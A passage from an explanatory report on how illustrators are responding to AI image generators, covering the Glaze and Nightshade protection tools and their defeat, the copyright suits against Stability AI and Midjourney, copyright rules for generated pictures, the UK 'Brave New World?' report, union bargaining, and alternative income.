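Illustrators can also try to make their pictures useless for imitation. In 2023 Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it. Generators such as Stable Diffusion convert each picture into a compact set of numbers that describe its features, and learn from those numbers. Glaze picks a style far from the artist's own, such as Cubism for someone who draws in charcoal, and adjusts the pixels until the numbers resemble those of a Cubist version. It keeps the changes small enough that people still see a charcoal drawing. A client who fine-tunes a generator on such pictures should get images closer to Cubism.

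In the Chicago team's tests, artists judged that Glaze had spoiled the imitation more than 92% of the time. Glaze's changes are most visible on flat colour and smooth backgrounds, a drawback for comic artists and many children's illustrators.

The same team released Nightshade in January 2024 to damage image generators. It can alter a picture of a dog so that a model's numerical representation of it resembles that of a cat, while the caption still reads "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The team needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to spoil how a version of Stable Diffusion drew one subject, because even a collection of billions contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. The team wanted to make licensing pictures cheaper for companies than taking them.

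Researchers later found ways to defeat both Glaze and Nightshade. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind found that ordinary image processing, such as enlarging a picture, largely undid the protection of Glaze and two similar tools. In 2025 researchers in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could remove them.

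The Chicago team can improve its software, but an illustrator can't update a picture that somebody has already downloaded, and that person needs only one working way to remove the protection, even years later. Neither Glaze nor Nightshade affects pictures that companies collected before 2023, or the models trained on them. Glaze probably still stops a client who tries once to fine-tune a model on an illustrator's work and then gives up, which may describe a good many clients. There is no evidence that Glaze has saved anyone's commissions. One illustrator can use Glaze alone, but Nightshade does nothing unless enough artists use it on the same subject and a company fails to filter their pictures out.

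Other artists have moved their work to other sites. In June 2024, when Meta's plans to train AI on public Instagram posts angered artists, Cara, a site that bans generated pictures from portfolios, grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in roughly a week. However, an illustrator who leaves Instagram gives up a place where art directors look for new illustrators.

### The artists' lawsuit in California

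Jingna Zhang, the photographer who founded Cara, and Karla Ortiz are two of the eight artists suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The suit began in January 2023, and the artists want to represent everyone whose copyrighted pictures the companies used for training. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), a court filing from both sides, the artists estimate that this class has millions of members.

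The artists' main claim is that the companies copied their pictures without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some such copying. The artists also claim that a trained model is itself an unlawful copy. According to the New York University law journal JIPEL, Judge William Orrick let this claim go ahead in August 2024 but noted that it depends on whether the artists' pictures exist inside the model in some form. The artists will find this hard to show except for pictures that a model can nearly reproduce, because the models are far too small to store their training pictures.

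The artists also bring a claim under trademark law, against Midjourney alone. They argue that it generates pictures in their distinctive styles and so misuses their "trade dress", the recognisable look of a seller's goods. This may be the most important claim in the case for most illustrators, because copyright doesn't protect a style, and a win on copying would not by itself stop a client from buying imitations of their style.

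PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will not hear arguments until 29 September 2027 on whether the artists can sue as a class and whether either side can win without a trial. The trial, once due to begin in September 2026, now has no date. The artists told the court that they had trouble finding a machine learning expert willing to testify, and that Stability AI had handed over about 100 terabytes of unindexed training data in more than 260,000 files. Their February complaint covers more datasets and proposes more classes, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026).

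If the judge refuses to let the artists sue as a class, each would have to sue alone, which very few could afford. Even if they win as a class, the payment may be small. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books as the new ceiling for such cases. Shared among two million artists, that would be $750 each before lawyers' fees, less than the fee for one good book cover. The artists' case also differs because Anthropic settled over downloading pirated copies, while most training pictures were on the open web.

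### Getty Images and the film studios

The picture library Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the same software. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the model was an "infringing copy", since it doesn't store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point on trade marks, because early versions had reproduced its watermarks.

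Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy of a work without containing a copy of it. The High Court gave it permission to appeal, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even if Getty wins, no British court will have decided whether training infringes copyright, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge asked for the order to record that Getty had pursued some claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on them.

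Getty's interests differ from those of the people who supply its pictures. Gould (2026) notes in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that Getty signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026, and questions what such deals mean for the fair treatment of artists.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros are suing Midjourney in California. They say that Midjourney copied their characters in training and gives subscribers copies of them (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Their claim is easier to prove than the artists' claim about style, because copyright does protect a character such as Superman, and a court can compare the pictures.

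The evidence in this case may be very detailed. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers all the pictures and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it is responsible for what its users copy, and the judge had not ruled on this request as of that order in late September.

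A studio victory would do little for the concept artists who drew the characters, since they mostly worked for wages or under contracts that gave the studio ownership. The studios may also want generators for themselves. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney asked the studios to reveal how they use AI internally and challenged the June ruling that refused the request. Picture-book illustrators who own the copyright in a recognisable character could gain, though, because they could bring the same kind of claim.

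### Pictures that clients can't own

Another copyright rule helps illustrators without their having to sue. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that a purely generated picture has no copyright protection, because typing an instruction, however detailed, gives the user too little control over the result. People can claim copyright only in what they contribute themselves, such as a drawing that remains visible in the finished picture or creative changes they make afterwards. Mills reports that the Supreme Court left the Office's position standing in March 2026, when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case in which Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his program as its author.

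A magazine that needs a picture for one week loses almost nothing by not owning it, unlike a company that sells its characters on toys. A publisher may not be able to stop a rival from using its generated cover picture on another book, although the title lettering and logo may have separate protection. Illustrators who secretly supply generated pictures can't grant an exclusive licence, because nobody owns the pictures.

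The rule can raise the maximum a client will pay an illustrator. In the earlier example, a publisher that could generate its own cover had no reason to pay an illustrator more than £575. If owning the copyright is worth £200 to the publisher, that maximum rises to £775. But the publisher could instead pay somebody £120 to redraw the main figure on a generated cover and claim copyright in that part. If this partial protection is good enough, the maximum rises only to £695.

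Unlike American law, Britain's 1988 copyright act protects "computer-generated" works and treats whoever arranged for their creation as the author. The American rule would still apply to books a British publisher sells in America.

### "Brave New World?" and the British government

In January 2026 the Association of Illustrators, the Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers, the Independent Society of Musicians and the actors' union Equity launched a joint report, *Brave New World?*. Together the five groups represent more than 80,000 people, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*.

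London Freelance Branch's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* lists the report's five demands: consent first, licensing instead of scraping, ethical use of training data, accountability and transparency, and remuneration and rights. Creative Boom says the evidence came from more than 10,000 creators, but the figures for illustrators are based on far fewer people. Publishers Weekly reports that 26% of the Society of Authors' illustrators had lost commissions. That figure matches the Society's January 2024 survey, so it was probably two years old by the launch.

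The case of the children's illustrator Chris Haughton shows what transparency and licensing rules could achieve. Publishers Weekly writes that the cover of his book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one training dataset, and that he got Midjourney to draw a squirrel in his style. Haughton could find his cover only because outsiders could search that dataset. Transparency rules would let other illustrators look for their work in datasets that companies keep secret. Licensing rules could earn him a payment for the cover, though payments for general training would probably be small. Neither rule would stop Midjourney's users from imitating his style, because copyright protects the cover but not the style.

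For that, illustrators would need something like the "personality rights" that the five bodies also want. According to The Stage, these would protect a person's name, likeness, performance and "distinctive creative identity" from commercial use without permission. Such a right would protect income more directly than anything else in the report, but it would be hard to draft. Illustrators learn by imitating each other, so a right broad enough to stop Midjourney could also stop a young illustrator whose drawings look a bit like Haughton's.

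In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on any work unless its owner had opted out. Creative workers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law. Until the law changes, a company that copies pictures in Britain for commercial training needs permission, but one that trains its model abroad can largely avoid British law, as the Getty case showed. In 2025 Baroness Kidron, the filmmaker and member of the House of Lords who wrote the report's foreword, tried unsuccessfully to have Parliament require AI companies to disclose what they train on.

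### Union contracts and why freelancers don't have them

Employees can bargain over AI through a union. Members of the Animation Guild, which represents artists at Hollywood's animation studios, ratified a contract in December 2024 that runs until mid-2027. It requires studios to notify artists when their work will require generative AI and to discuss the effects if asked, but it doesn't let artists refuse to use the tools or set a minimum number of staff. Some members campaigned against the contract for these reasons. A union could also negotiate over which tasks stay with people, which would protect artists' drawing work as well as their pay.

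Union contracts on AI in video games have mostly covered jobs other than art. In December 2023, Microsoft's games company ZeniMax agreed to warn its game testers' union before introducing AI that might affect their work, and to bargain over it on request. Video game actors struck for nearly eleven months and in 2025 won the right to be asked before a company makes a digital copy of them. Strikes work better for actors than for artists because a company can't easily replace a particular voice without copying it.

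Most freelance illustrators can't bargain like this, because the law treats each of them as a separate business. American labour law gives independent contractors no right to a union contract. If illustrators agreed on a minimum fee, competition authorities in Britain or America could treat the agreement as price-fixing. The European Union relaxed its approach in 2022 for some self-employed people who work alone and deal with much larger clients. Trade bodies elsewhere can still draft model contracts, advise on fees and lobby. Collecting societies can license the copyrights of thousands of artists at once, so the five bodies' demand for licensing is more practical than a joint price for covers.

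Collective refusal is also harder for illustrators than for a studio's artists, who share one employer and can stop work on the same day, because illustrators have thousands of clients who each order a few pictures a year.

Even a legal price agreement would have limited power. If every illustrator refused to draw a cover for less than £800, a publisher that should pay no more than £575 would generate its own, and the illustrators would lose the job. An agreement would stop illustrators from undercutting each other when a client needs a person, but it wouldn't make the generator less attractive. Only copyright rules, licence fees or publishers' bans on generated art can do that, so freelancers have good reason to put their collective effort into the law.

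### Changing what to sell, or leaving

An illustrator who can't wait for the law can sell something else. Becoming an art director, who briefs and chooses instead of drawing, often pays better, but a studio that needed five illustrators doesn't need five art directors. Physical work has the advantage that a client can't download an ink drawing or a painted wall. Teaching and selling directly to the public avoid commissioning clients altogether. The table shows roughly what it would take to replace one £800 cover, using invented but plausible prices:

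| Way of earning £800 | Earnings after costs | Number needed | How much drawing it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints | £18 each | 45 | One picture, sold many times |
| Original drawings | £160 each | 5 | A new drawing for each sale |
| Monthly subscriptions | £4 per subscriber | 200 for a month | Regular new work on the illustrator's own subjects |
| Teaching workshops | £200 a day | 4 days | Mostly demonstrations |

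Direct sales best protect both income and drawing, but they require an audience. An illustrator who wanted £24,000 a year from subscriptions alone would need 500 subscribers, or 50,000 followers if one in a hundred pays. Biddulph built his audience during the pandemic by teaching children to draw on YouTube, where his videos had millions of views. Most illustrators don't have a following like that, and they now compete for attention with an enormous number of generated pictures.

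No survey has counted how many illustrators have responded in each of these ways. Changing subject seems to be rare, at least on Pixiv, where even the illustrators who faced the most AI pictures mostly kept drawing the same franchises. The 6% of creators in the Nikkei survey who were stopping or thinking about it were only about 18 people. The 29% fall in artists selling pictures made without AI at the stock library is also inconclusive, since some of those who left may now sell elsewhere.

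Leaving is also hard to count because it is often gradual. An illustrator who goes from forty commissions a year to ten and takes a part-time teaching job may still call herself an illustrator on forms. Some who leave end up better off. Someone who earned £18,000 a year from illustration and takes a £28,000 office job gains £10,000 a year, but has to fit any drawing into evenings and weekends.
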